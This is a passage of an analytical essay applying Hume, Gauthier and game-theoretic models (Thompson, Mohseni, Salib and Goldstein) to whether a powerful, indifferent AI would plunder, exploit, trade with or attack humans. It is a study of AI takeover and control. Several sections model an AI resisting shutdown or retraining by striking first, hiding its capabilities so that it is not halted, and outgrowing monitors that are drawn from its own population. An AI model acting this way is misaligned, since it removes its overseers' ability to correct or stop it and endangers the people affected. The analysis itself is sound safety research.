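On Hume's account, people owe no justice to creatures too weak to make them feel their anger, though kindness should still lead people to treat those creatures gently. People would be in the weaker position if an indifferent agent, such as a paperclip maker, were so strong that it could ignore their anger. It would then have no duty of justice toward them, and no kindness to make it treat them gently.

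Kindness might not protect the weaker side very well. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, points out that on Hume's account people mostly help those close to them, and that someone who does nothing for strangers isn't vicious. A kind agent could also decide for itself what was good for the weak. In an example Zagorac takes from Michael Ridge, space travellers find a less advanced people whose planet faces an ecological disaster. These people understand the danger and refuse to leave, but the travellers move them by force, convinced that they are doing good.

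### Barry's and Nussbaum's objections

Martha Nussbaum objects that Hume's conditions exclude people with disabilities, women and animals from justice. Hume does mention women, and says that many nations have reduced them to something like slavery. He also says that Europeans were "tempted" to imagine themselves as far above American Indians as above animals, and that they then gave up all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The word "tempted" suggests he thought they were mistaken.

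Simon Hope defends Hume by pointing out that the weak creatures belong to another species. On this reading, Hume thought that human beings depend on each other too much to be so unequal. But that defence doesn't help the towns, since a superintelligence isn't human and may not depend on anyone.

Zagorac reports that Brian Barry pointed out in 1989 that humans would themselves be the weak creatures if they met a species with much better technology. Barry thought that on Hume's view justice would then lapse at once, even among humans. That last step seems doubtful, because Hume says that a family cut off from everyone else still needs rules among its own members. Similarly, the towns would still need rules about who owns which mine, even if the agent ignored those rules.

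Barry also suggests a more sympathetic reading of Hume. In *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, a section of *Theories of Justice* (1989), he says Hume's account has "impressive explanatory power" as a theory of when moral constraints actually work. It explains why victors have enslaved the people they conquered, why European settlers nearly exterminated the native peoples of North America and Australia, and why humans treat other animals as they do. On this reading, the towns can accept Hume's prediction that the agent will rob them and still say that it wrongs them.

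Annette Baier reads Hume similarly in *Hume on Resentment*. Children have rights under laws that only adults made, so creatures too weak to help make the rules might still have rights under them, though they can't count on the stronger side to include them. Baier thinks Hume was really writing about men and women here. Hume says men acting together are strong enough to keep women down, but women can usually break up this alliance with charm and persuasion. So a weaker side may do better if it can divide the stronger one.

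### Gauthier's proviso

Gauthier's proviso, a rule against making others worse off, is meant to protect the weaker side before any bargaining begins. Under this rule, people are worse off if they do less well than they would have done without the other party.

Suppose a town would earn 10 a year from its zinc if the agent didn't exist. The agent threatens to flood the mine, which would leave the town with 2, unless the town hands over half the zinc. The town would do better to accept, since it would keep 5 instead of 2. But the proviso forbids the deal, because the agent gains by leaving the town with less than the 10 it would have had without the agent.

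The town would get 10 if the other party didn't exist (its *no-interaction baseline*) and 2 if bargaining failed (its *disagreement point*). A threat can push the disagreement point far below the baseline, and Gauthier wants people to bargain as if nobody had made any threats.

He argues that the stronger side should accept this because agreements based on threats tend to collapse when the threats stop. In one of his stories, slave-owners free their slaves in return for continued service. The owners no longer have to pay for whips and chains, and the slaves no longer suffer beatings, so both sides gain. But once free, the slaves have no reason to go on serving. If the owners want willing service, they have to offer terms that free people would accept.

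This argument holds only if using force takes a lot of resources or works badly. If the agent can keep its dam ready with almost no effort, it can threaten the town forever and never needs the town's willing service. Gauthier accepts that among unequals one side may gain most by coercing the other, and that his theory then gives it no reason to stop. Constrained maximization doesn't change this, because a constrained maximizer keeps fair agreements only with people whose cooperation is worth having.

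### Four situations in which theft may not pay

Thompson asks when stealing everything would be against the agent's own interests, without requiring the agent to accept any principle. He starts with people who can punish the agent, then considers people in steadily worse positions.

In his opening case, the towns have a government that can fine the agent, limit its electricity and computing power, or cut off its internet access. The agent would rather steal zinc than buy it, but would rather buy it than be punished for stealing it. The threat of punishment works only if the agent expects the towns to carry it out. Suppose a theft would cost them 8. If recovering the zinc and punishing the agent would cost 3, they would do it, so the agent buys. If doing so would cost 12, they would accept the loss, so the agent steals. The agent might also steal a little at a time, keeping each theft too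 small to be worth punishing.

Next, Thompson supposes that the agent is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. If it plunders the towns, people can move to a rival's territory and take their skills and equipment with them, though not the ore. The agent may then prefer to "skim", taking little enough that they stay. This works only if at least one rival treats newcomers better than the local agent treats people it has plundered. Thompson suggests that a rival might want less zinc or be more benevolent. If all the agents are equally greedy or have made a pact, people gain nothing by moving.

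In the third case people cannot leave, because one agent rules everyone. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea of an *encompassing interest*. A ruler who takes a share of everything people produce has a reason to keep them productive. People who lose everything this year will dig less next year, so the agent may tax them instead, leaving just enough to make further work worthwhile.

The same calculation applies to skimming and taxing. Let *S* be what the agent gets by plundering in the first year, *s* what it gets each year after that, and *T* what it gets each year by taxing. The discount factor *δ*, which is between 0 and 1, measures its patience. If *δ* is 0.9, zinc that arrives next year is worth 90% as much to the agent as zinc it has now. Taxing forever is worth

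*T* + *δT* + *δ*²*T* + … = *T*/(1 − *δ*)

and plundering is worth

*S* + *δs* + *δ*²*s* + … = *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*)

Taxing is at least as good when

*T*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives *T* ≥ *S* − *δS* + *δs*, so *δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*, and therefore

*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*)

Suppose plunder brings in 10 the first year and 1 a year afterward, while taxes bring in 4 every year. Taxing is then worth at least as much to the agent as plunder only if *δ*, the weight it gives next year's income relative to this year's, is at least 6/9, or about 0.67.

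| *δ* | Value of taxing | Value of plundering | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 11 | Plunders |
| 0.67 | 12 | 12 | Doesn't mind which |
| 0.9 | 40 | 19 | Taxes |

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But its behavior also depends on whether it expects to stay in charge. If it thinks there is a 40% chance each year that people will shut it down or a rival will take over, it should act as if *δ* were 0.6, even if it cares equally about every year, and it will plunder. Thompson warns that training AI systems to care only about the near future, which some researchers recommend as a safety measure, could make a powerful system more destructive.

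Thompson admits that a patient ruler might enslave people, and says it would provide food, healthcare and education only to the extent that they raised output. Thrasymachus's shepherd looks after his sheep for a similar reason. A ruler with this motive has no reason to feed people who will never work again, unless neglecting them makes the others work less.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, the agent will deal with the towns only once, so it has no interest in their future output. He adapts this case from Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in late precolonial west central Africa. The argument goes like this:

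1. If the towns dig a large surplus, the agent will steal it.
2. They know this, so they dig only enough zinc for their own use.
3. The agent would then gain almost nothing by stealing, so it can either ignore the towns or pay them now to dig more later.
4. It pays if the zinc is worth more to it than ignoring them, even after allowing for the delay.

If the zinc would be worth 6 to the agent on delivery, and the agent could gain 3 by ignoring the towns and doing something else, then the agent pays in advance as long as it values later zinc at least half as much as zinc now.

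This is a clever argument, because even an overwhelmingly strong agent can't steal zinc that nobody has dug up. But Thompson assumes the towns benefit equally from the advance whether or not they do the digging they promised, which leaves out the temptation to take the money and not dig. If the towns would rather lose what the agent could seize from them afterward than do the digging, the agent should expect them to cheat and so refuse to pay.

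He also assumes that the agent can only trade with the towns, steal from them or ignore them. It can't force them to dig by threatening to drown them. An agent that can easily make this threat may not need to pay anyone. The towns could still refuse, but refusing would be much worse for them than being ignored.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient agent that people can neither punish nor escape. But his argument about taxing also assumes that *T* is greater than *s*. Suppose that after clearing out the towns the agent could run the mine with its own drills and get 5 a year. Then *s* is 5 and *T* is still 4, so *δ* would have to be at least 6/5. That is impossible, so even the most patient agent would plunder. The towns are safe from this only while the agent gets more from the mine with their help than by running it alone.

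He briefly considers an agent that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might cause terrible pollution, and suggests that people could pay it to stop. But it is hard to see what they could pay with if they have nothing it wants.

### Whether people would stay worth paying

Thompson thinks human output would keep its value because of *comparative advantage*, the idea that a party can gain by trading even with someone who is worse at everything, if that person gives up less by doing a particular job. Mohseni (2026) reports in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that the economics writer Noah Smith makes a similar argument. Smith argues that there may still be well-paid work for most people even if AI is better at every task, because the supply of AI is limited.

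Here is a made-up example in which one of the agent's machines can spend a day refining zinc or designing better drills:

| | Zinc per day | Designs per day | Designs given up per kg of zinc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 kg | 50 | 0.5 |
| Miner | 2 kg | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The machine is far better than the miner at both refining zinc and producing designs. But for each kilogram of zinc it refines, it produces half a design fewer, so it gains by buying zinc from the miner for anything less than half a design per kilogram. The miner refines two kilograms a day, so a day of the miner's work is worth up to one design to the machine.

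Now suppose that the land and energy that keep the miner alive for a day could instead run another machine for a tenth of a day, producing five designs. The agent would then gain more by taking the miner's land and energy than by buying his zinc, even though his comparative advantage hasn't changed. Smith notes an exception of this kind: if energy can be turned into computing power, an agent might gain by starving people to make more AI.

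Comparative advantage shows that the agent can gain by trading with a miner who is already there, but not that the miner will earn enough to live on. The argument is strongest while a shortage of something other than land or energy, such as chips, limits how many machines the agent can run. Horses are a discouraging precedent. Mohseni points out that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

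In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) accept that a useful AI too weak to overpower people might make a mutually beneficial deal with them. But if the AI wants to preserve itself, they expect the deal to last only until it can take over. Deals between human groups tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning a fight. For example, two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each could destroy the other, but that peace is in danger if one finds a way to attack without retaliation.

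They also consider the hopeful comparison of AI to a predator, which has reason not to hunt its prey to extinction because it needs food. This is roughly the position of Thompson's patient tax collector. They think an invasive species may be a better comparison, since companies are designing AI to do what people do now, and native species usually fare badly against a newcomer that does the same things better. The comparison supports their conclusion only if AI takes over those roles and also needs the same resources. They offer little evidence that both will happen, but anyone relying on Thompson's argument has to explain why they won't both happen.

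### What exchange can secure

Mohseni models mathematically what happens to people as an AI comes to need them less. The model tests the hope for *mutualism*, a biologist's term for a relationship that benefits both partners. Humans and the AI have a mutualism if their agreement leaves each better off than it would be with no interaction, which for humans means better off than before AI.

The two sides divide one unit of resources. People get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. The AI has three important features:

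- Its capability, *κ*, is how much of its goal it can achieve with each unit of resources, such as how many paperclips it can make.
- Its independence, *θ*, is the fraction of its normal productivity that it would keep without human help. At *θ* = 0 it can do nothing without people, and at *θ* = 1 it doesn't need them at all.
- Its alignment, *α*, is the weight it gives to human welfare. It ranks outcomes by (1 − *α*) × its own output + *α* × human welfare. An indifferent agent has an *α* of 0.

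Human welfare is 1 − *e*<sup>−*rx*</sup>, where *x* is the share of resources humans hold and *r* is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans hold all the resources and *r* is 1, so their welfare is 1 − *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or about 0.63. If AI raises *r* to 10, they can reach the same welfare with a share of 0.1, because 10 × 0.1 = 1.

Proposition 1 asks whether an indifferent AI and humans could both gain from a deal. Without people, the AI has all the resources but only a fraction *θ* of its productivity, so it produces *κθ*. If it leaves people a share *x* that is large enough to keep their labour and institutions going, it works at full productivity and produces *κ*(1 − *x*). It gains from this only if

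*κ*(1 − *x*) > *κθ*

which means that *x* must be less than 1 − *θ*. People gain only if *x* is more than 0.1. So both can gain only if *θ* is below 0.9, assuming that a share of 0.1 is also enough to keep human labour and institutions going.

If *θ* is 0.8, for example, leaving people a share of 0.15 raises the AI's output from 0.8*κ* to 0.85*κ*, and human welfare rises to about 0.78. If *θ* is 0.95, the AI will leave them at most 0.05, which gives them a welfare of about 0.39. Capability cancels out of the inequality, so people may be safer with a highly capable AI that still depends on them than with a much less capable one that doesn't.

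Competition between AIs can't push the human share above 1 − *θ* either. AIs that compete to work with people will offer them a larger share, but none will offer more than human help is worth to it. Thompson's rival AIs can therefore get people better terms for their help, but they can't make an AI need that help.

People may also get more if they can damage an AI that refuses to deal with them. At *θ* = 1, this requires being able to destroy more than a tenth of what it could produce. Suppose they can destroy 5 units of output. This is half of what the AI could produce if *κ* is 10, but only half a percent if *κ* is 1,000. Since such an AI would be better off without people, Mohseni doesn't count the arrangement as a mutualism.

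### Deals that leave people worse off

Proposition 1 is about what deals are possible. Under Proposition 2, people may not get a good deal, because an AI with much more bargaining power pays them only what they would have if talks broke down or what it takes to keep them working, whichever is larger.

Suppose people's old level of welfare was 0.63, and that they would lose half of it if talks failed, leaving them with about 0.32. Suppose also that a share of 0.05 is enough to keep them working, and that this share gives them about 0.39. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, people end up with about that much, well below their old level, even if the AI can do nothing without them.

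In Mohseni's illustrative scenario, the AI becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining, while *r* stays at 3. People could gain from a deal until *θ* reaches about 0.67, but the deal they actually get leaves them worse off than before AI once *θ* reaches about 0.34. In a broader test of thousands of combinations of assumptions, a deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62.3% of cases, but without any alignment the two sides reached one in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on which assumptions the test included, so they aren't probabilities.

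Thompson's taxed towns are in much the same position, since the ruler leaves them enough to keep working. Thompson counts this as avoiding catastrophe, while Mohseni counts it as a failure if people were better off before AI. The two papers disagree more about what counts as success than about how an indifferent agent treats useful people. Their deeper difference is that Thompson's taxing argument assumes people will remain useful, whereas Mohseni also asks what happens when *θ* reaches 1.

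Mohseni also finds that the AI may need humans in general without having to pay any particular group much. If several identical towns can each supply all the zinc the AI needs, they will undercut each other until the winning town gets only what it would have had without a deal. The towns could avoid this by selling their zinc jointly. A small group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as its chips, may do very well while most people don't.

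### How much an independent AI would have to care

Once *θ* is 1, an indifferent AI gains nothing by leaving people any resources. Proposition 3 asks how much it would have to care about them to leave them better off than before AI. Giving people a share *x* reduces its output by *κx*, so it prefers this to giving them nothing only if

*α* × human welfare > (1 − *α*) × *κx*

People need a share of more than 0.1. Each further bit of resources adds less to their welfare than the last, so the AI gets the best return on its sacrifice near that minimum, where their welfare is about 0.63. Putting in these values and rearranging shows that *α* must be at least

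0.1*κ*/(0.1*κ* + 0.63)

This comes to about 0.61 when *κ* is 10 and 0.99 when *κ* is 1,000. If the AI also has all the bargaining power, it gives people only as much as it wants to, so the amount it has to care rises to about 0.73 when *κ* is 10 and more than 0.99 when *κ* is 1,000.

These numbers depend on the units in which Mohseni measures human welfare and the AI's output, so an *α* of 0.61 doesn't describe any particular amount of kindness. The important result is that the required *α* approaches 1 as capability grows, because a more capable AI could do more with the resources it gives up.

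Proposition 4 covers the period before the AI is fully independent. If there is a deal, the human share never rises when the AI becomes more independent, when it gains bargaining power, or when people would lose more from a breakdown. So the amount of alignment people need never falls. All three changes weaken people's position, and together they might do so long before the AI is fully independent (*θ* = 1).

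### Whether an AI's goals would be insatiable

The claim that alignment must be nearly perfect depends on a premise Mohseni calls *insatiable goals*. Under this premise, as an AI becomes more capable, the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI grows without limit relative to its value to people at their old level of welfare.

The premise is that the AI can always use more resources and that its use for them grows faster than people's. The first claim is more plausible for an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible than for Bostrom's agent that wants just 32. If the second is false and human productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability, the requirement under full bargaining power stays at about 0.73 in the example, however capable the AI becomes.

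Mohseni replies that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce these needs only so far. But this doesn't show that they would still need a large *share* of resources if an AI gained access to those beyond Earth. Christiano's view that a superintelligence could spare people while giving up almost nothing implies that the necessary share is tiny. If people could live as well as before on a billionth of the total, even an AI with a *κ* of 1,000 and all the bargaining power would need an *α* of only about 0.000003. Mohseni's result is alarming if the AI's capability grows much faster than the share people need shrinks, but it doesn't show that this will happen.

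It would also help if the value of the AI's goal didn't grow with its capability. Mohseni tested cases where the AI was very independent, had most of the bargaining power and could do people great harm. The median requirement was an *α* of 0.984 if the value grew and 0.511 if it didn't. Some care was still usually necessary. People who want to keep the power to correct an AI may need it to care about them even if its goal is modest, because correcting it could mean changing that goal.

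None of this helps with an indifferent AI, which at *θ* = 1 won't give up even a billionth of the resources if it has a use for them. Mohseni accepts that an AI that can get everything it wants without touching what people have may simply leave them alone. They would then be no worse off, but they wouldn't gain from the relationship either. Barnett's argument that a powerful AI would have little reason to attack us fits this case. But people could lose what they have even without an attack, because a much richer AI could outbid them for land, energy and materials.

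Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside our cells, descend from free-living bacteria, and people have kept farm animals for thousands of years. Mohseni argues that such partnerships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides*, for example, lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work. The survival of farm animals also offers the weaker side little reassurance, since people decide how the animals live, breed and die.

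### Whether caring AIs would last

Even if some AIs care enough about people, they may lose out to others that don't. In Proposition 7, different versions of an AI spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned version leaves a share of its resources to people, while a misaligned version keeps everything but risks a penalty.

Suppose the aligned version gives people 10% of what it has and keeps 90%. Monitors catch 30% of the misaligned AIs and take half of what they have, for an average loss of 15%. The misaligned version keeps 85% on average, so it gradually dies out. If monitors catch only 15% of the misaligned AIs, the average loss falls to 7.5%, and the misaligned version keeps 92.5% and takes over. In general, to protect aligned AIs, the average loss has to be larger than the share they give away, so more generous AIs need stricter monitoring.

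The problem is worse if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population. As the misaligned version spreads, fewer monitors are willing to catch it. Suppose they would catch 30% of misaligned AIs if every monitor were aligned, and that this rate falls in proportion as monitors become misaligned. The tipping point is then

1 − 0.10/(0.5 × 0.30) = 1/3

The misaligned version dies out if it makes up less than a third of the population and takes over if it makes up more than a third. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

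This result assumes that AIs spread faster when they keep more resources, which needn't be true while people decide which systems to copy. A developer can retire a profitable AI that cheats people, and customers can stop using it. Mohseni counts both as penalties, so they fit the model. But a company may be reluctant to retire an AI that makes it more money, and its customers may not notice that the AI is taking resources from someone else.

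## Contracts, legal rights and penalties as reasons to keep the peace

An indifferent agent might keep the peace if the law gave it something to lose. Current law gives an AI nothing to lose, since the company that made it owns it and may copy, alter or delete it at will. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this makes AI more dangerous, and that the law should let capable AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. Their argument is about human safety, so it doesn't assume that AIs are conscious or deserve anything.

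### Why each side might strike first

Suppose a company's AI has goals that overlap with the company's own by 40%. The company would prefer an AI whose goals overlap by 80%, so it has reason to switch off or retrain the one it has. Either would stop the AI from pursuing its present goals, so the AI has reason to resist. If it does, the government will probably take the company's side.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and an AI. Each side can either ignore the other and pursue its own aims or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently. Shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as a human attack.

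| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for humans. This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other.

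Only the order of the payoffs matters, but that order assumes that the winner gains a lot from what the loser would have used and that attacking is better than waiting to defend. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game. For example, if peace were worth 6,000 to each side, neither would want to attack unless it expected the other to.

A promise of peace doesn't change the payoffs in the table. Even if the AI believes that humans will keep their promise, it still gains 2,000 by breaking its own. A contract doesn't help either, because if the AI overthrew humanity, no court would be left to enforce it. Threats of punishment also fail, because the AI already expects humans to delete it.

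A ban on deleting AIs could solve this only if there is enough to give both sides what they need. Suppose owners may work an AI as hard as they like but may not destroy it, and that an obedient AI then gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI does better by obeying than by attacking, and humans do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone. This requires the AI to get more than 1,000 and humans to keep more than 3,000, which would be impossible if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The ban also leaves humans worse off than unlimited exploitation would, so the AI may expect them to repeal it.

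### What repeated trade adds

Contracts can work for small exchanges even though they can't prevent a war. If the paperclip maker orders zinc from the towns, each side has reason to cheat, as Gauthier's two traders do, but a court can remove that reason by making a cheater pay damages. In Salib and Goldstein's numbers, an honest trade is then worth 3 to each side, and cheating is worth only 2 to the cheater.

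An honest trade brings each side only 3, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack, but it can be repeated as long as neither side attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than a successful attack would bring. Because humans also gain from continued trade, they have a reason to keep respecting the AI's rights that they didn't have under the ban on deletion.

The right to make contracts would be useless to an AI if its owner could seize whatever it earned, so it also needs property rights. It needs the right to sue because otherwise people could extort its earnings by threatening to wreck its computers. Salib and Goldstein compare this to Portugal, where inquisitors went after the richest Jewish merchants because the threat of the Inquisition let them take the merchants' wealth.

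Their model leaves out impatience, which they say would generally mean only that more trades were needed. This isn't always true. Let *δ* again be the weight an agent gives to next year's gains relative to this year's. If it makes one trade a year, trading forever is worth

3/(1 − *δ*)

When *δ* is 0.99, this comes to 300, so the total never reaches 5,000, however many trades follow. Trade has to be frequent or valuable to be worth more than an attack. An agent with a *δ* of 0.9 that makes 1,000 trades a year, each worth 3, values trading forever at 30,000 and should keep the peace. But if better machines let it do most of this work itself, so that each trade gains it only 0.3, trading forever is worth 3,000 and attacking gains it more.

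Fear can cause a war even when trade is worth more than attack. An agent that trades with people who are about to attack it gets nothing, so if it expects an attack it should strike first. Salib and Goldstein think the law can help by showing each side what the other intends. They argue that each side's behaviour depends on the law as well as on deeper incentives. Judges, police officers and company managers mostly follow the rules as written, and few of them would honour an AI's contract if the AI were legally property.

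They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but they come from groups of humans, and the gap in ability between such groups is far smaller than the gap between humans and a superintelligence would be.

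### Penalties for an agent with something to lose

In Thompson's opening case, the towns could deter theft by fining the agent or limiting its electricity. Salib and Goldstein add that such penalties deter an agent only if it expects to keep something by behaving well. An AI that owns money can lose it, and a court can bar it from certain kinds of business, much as a dishonest lawyer can lose his licence.

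Suppose an agent would gain 40 by secretly buying weapons, and regulators would catch it 25% of the time. If it keeps the weapons even when caught, the fine has to be more than 160 to deter it, because a quarter of 160 is 40. An agent that owns only 100 can't pay such a fine, so the law would need some other penalty, such as cutting off its computing power.

Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight, and from buying weapons or political influence. AIs might also have to keep records of how they use their computing power. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty for a violation on how much it helped the AI escape control, rather than on the harm done, as is usual for damages, because an AI that secretly makes itself more capable may not have harmed anyone yet. For similar reasons, they would deny AIs any right to copy themselves freely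 or to keep their activities private.

### Who enforces the law when humans cannot

This proposal applies to moderately powerful AIs, which could do great damage but would risk something by fighting. Salib and Goldstein accept that the most capable systems "may simply not need anything from humans" and may face no danger in attacking them. In that case, rights would give such systems no reason to keep the peace.

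They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point. It would need weapons that killed people using few resources, left everything valuable intact and worked too fast for anyone to retaliate. It would also have to gain nothing from human work. They suggest that greater power might even make people safer for a time. An AI short of energy might want the energy that people need to survive. If it invented a working fusion reactor, it might run short of computer chips instead, which people can live without. This is possible, but an AI that can invent a fusion reactor might also find a way to make more chips.

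According to Mohseni, "Prefer Law To Values" (2009), by the economist Robin Hanson, argues that a law everyone accepts matters most. Hanson thinks humans could then live on retirement income from what they own, even if they had no work to sell and AIs didn't share their values.

Many retired people couldn't defend their homes against a gang of young men, but they rarely have to, because the police would come. Police officers have reason to protect old people, since they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. A superintelligence will never become human, so it has no similar reason to protect people.

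Hanson's defenders could reply that AIs will need property law to deal with each other. If they seized human land, each might worry about losing its own property next. This would be a good reason for restraint if AIs couldn't easily distinguish human property from their own. But European settlers in North America enforced contracts among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there.

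Mohseni asks who would enforce such a law once humans no longer could. If another AI enforces it, people depend on whether that AI cares about them. If the constraint is built into the AI itself, it is a form of alignment. If AIs remain tools, the same question applies to the people who control them. In each case, people still rely on the enforcer's values. This fits Glaucon's view that justice is a compromise that only the weak need.

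The law can still protect people while they have enough leverage to back it up. In Mohseni's model, their leverage is the share of the AI's output that it would lose without their help, plus the share they could destroy in a conflict. It is enough if it is greater than the share of resources they need. Suppose they need 10%, their help is worth 5%, and they could destroy 8%. Their leverage is 13%, which is enough. If the AI's output grows tenfold and the amount people can destroy stays the same, that 8% becomes 0.8%. Their leverage falls to 5.8%, below the 10% they need, and the law no longer protects them.

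### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

People who can enforce a bargain today may refuse it because they expect to lose that ability. Mohseni takes this idea from the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell, who study why states go to war when both would be better off with a settlement. A rising state can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so a declining state may prefer to fight now. Thucydides similarly blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's alarm at the growth of Athens.

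In a made-up example, there are 100 units of resources in each of two years. A war destroys 20 units a year from then on, and the winner takes the other 80. People would have a 90% chance of winning a war in the first year but only a 10% chance in the second, because the agent is improving quickly.

If people attack in the first year, they can expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 units in each year, or 144 in total. If they wait, the agent can expect to win 0.9 × 80 = 72 units by attacking in the second year, so it won't accept less than 72, and people can keep at most 28 that year. Even if the agent gives them all 100 units in the first year, they get only 128 in total.

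| | People's total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| People attack in the first year | 144 | 16 |
| Best peace for people without a binding promise | 128 | 72 |
| Binding promise to give people 75 units each year | 150 | 50 |

Both sides prefer the binding promise to a war in the first year. But in the second year the agent would get only 25 units by keeping the promise and could expect 72 by fighting. People know this, so they attack first, even though the agent has done them no harm and would gladly have signed.

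In this example, the agent's growth causes the war only because it is so fast. If people still had a 50% chance of winning in the second year, the agent could expect only 40 units from fighting, and people could keep up to 60. Their total could then reach 160, so they would have no need to attack. A shutdown system that worked only some of the time might keep the peace in this way.

Goldstein applies this account of war to AI in "Will AI and humanity go to war?" (2026). According to Mohseni, Goldstein thinks commitment problems and failures of information are unusually likely between humans and AI. In Mohseni's own model, the two can combine. If people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an AI that cared about them could have reason to hide its abilities. People might then fail to notice that they were losing leverage.

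### When people would halt development

People may be able to stop an AI's development without starting a war. In Proposition 5, Mohseni specifies when they would do so. After a first period, people can either halt the AI's progress and keep their existing terms, or let it continue and negotiate new terms with a more capable AI.

Suppose again that a share of 0.1 is enough to keep people as well off as before AI. In the first period, the AI's capability is 10 and people have a share of 0.15. In the second, its capability would be 100, and it could keep 95% of its productivity without human help. An indifferent AI would then leave people a share of at most 0.05.

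| | Human welfare | AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| People halt development | 0.78 | 8.5 |
| Development continues without a binding promise | At most 0.39 | At least 95 |
| Development continues and the AI must leave people 0.16 | 0.80 | 84 |

People do better to halt than to continue without a binding promise. But if they halt, the AI loses most of what it could have produced, and people end up slightly worse off than they would with a promise of 0.16. As before, though, the AI could gain at least 11 by breaking the promise later.

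Mohseni proves that if people would halt at one level of AI independence and bargaining power, they would also halt at any higher level where the two sides could still reach an agreement. The same is true if people would lose more from a conflict. If the AI could bind itself in advance, people would halt only when no later agreement could make one side better off without making the other worse off.

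Moderate care from the AI can make halting more common. In one of Mohseni's examples, people halted wastefully in 65% of the tested combinations of independence and bargaining power when the AI was indifferent. This share rose to 86% at an alignment of 0.8, because the AI was then generous in the first period and people had more to lose by continuing. It fell to 43% at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998.

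If a binding agreement is possible, people should make it while they can still halt development, because the terms will reflect each side's bargaining power at the time. Mohseni also warns that the agreement must bind a party that may later outthink whoever enforces it, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

While people are stronger, an early agreement also requires the AI to trust them not to take its property or switch it off. The rights Salib and Goldstein propose could help, because people would lose valuable trade by breaking their word. But those rights don't remove the later danger if both sides know when human work will stop being useful. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation in their model requires trade with no fixed end. If both sides knew the date of the last profitable trade, each would have reason to attack just before the other did.

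### Whether rights would speed the loss of leverage

An AI that can own property can buy chips, robots and mines. Each purchase may make it less dependent on people, so the trade that keeps the peace now could leave people unable to win a later war.

Salib and Goldstein reply that rights can make a difference only to AIs of moderate power. People can control a weak AI whether or not it has rights, and an overwhelmingly strong one will do as it likes, in which case "We are dead either way." In their model, an AI of moderate power would attack almost at once if it had no rights, so at worst rights delay the war. They admit that the delay could be harmful, because people might have won the earlier war and learned not to build such AIs again.

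Suppose war is certain without rights for the AI, and people would have a 60% chance of winning it now. If they grant rights instead, they survive only if the AI never becomes overwhelmingly strong or never turns on them. Granting rights is the better choice if the chance of surviving that way is above 60%. But if the chance of war without rights is only 50%, and people otherwise stay safely in control, their chance of survival without granting rights is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Granting rights would then have to give them a better than 80% chance of survival. Salib and Goldstein's conclusion therefore depends heavily on their claim that war is almost certain without rights, which comes from the numbers in their first table.

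The duties they would attach to rights could make peace more likely, but some would be hard to maintain. One proposed duty would forbid AIs from getting better at jobs that people still do best. This would keep people useful, but they would lose the benefit of AIs doing those jobs well, and a country that dropped the rule might gain an advantage over its rivals.

Companies might also refuse to build AIs that have rights. In the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib discusses whether companies could build such AIs profitably. A company has less reason to train an AI if the AI keeps what it earns, unless the law lets the company recover its costs or take a share.

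### Agents that want to do harm

Contracts work by making both sides better off, but a hostile agent counts the human gain as a loss. Suppose an agent values a trade at its own gain plus *w* times the human gain. With Salib and Goldstein's gain of 3 for each side, the trade is worth 3 + 3*w* to the agent. An indifferent agent (*w* = 0) needs 1,667 trades for peace to be worth more than an attack. If *w* is −0.5, each trade is worth 1.5, and the agent needs 3,334. If *w* is −1, each trade is worth nothing, so no number of trades can make peace worth more than an attack.

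People could try to keep the peace by accepting worse terms. If the agent gained 4 from each trade and people gained 2, an agent with a *w* of −1 would value the trade at 4 − 2 = 2. But a hostile agent also dislikes everything people already have, so it may prefer war even when it gets nearly all the gains from trade.

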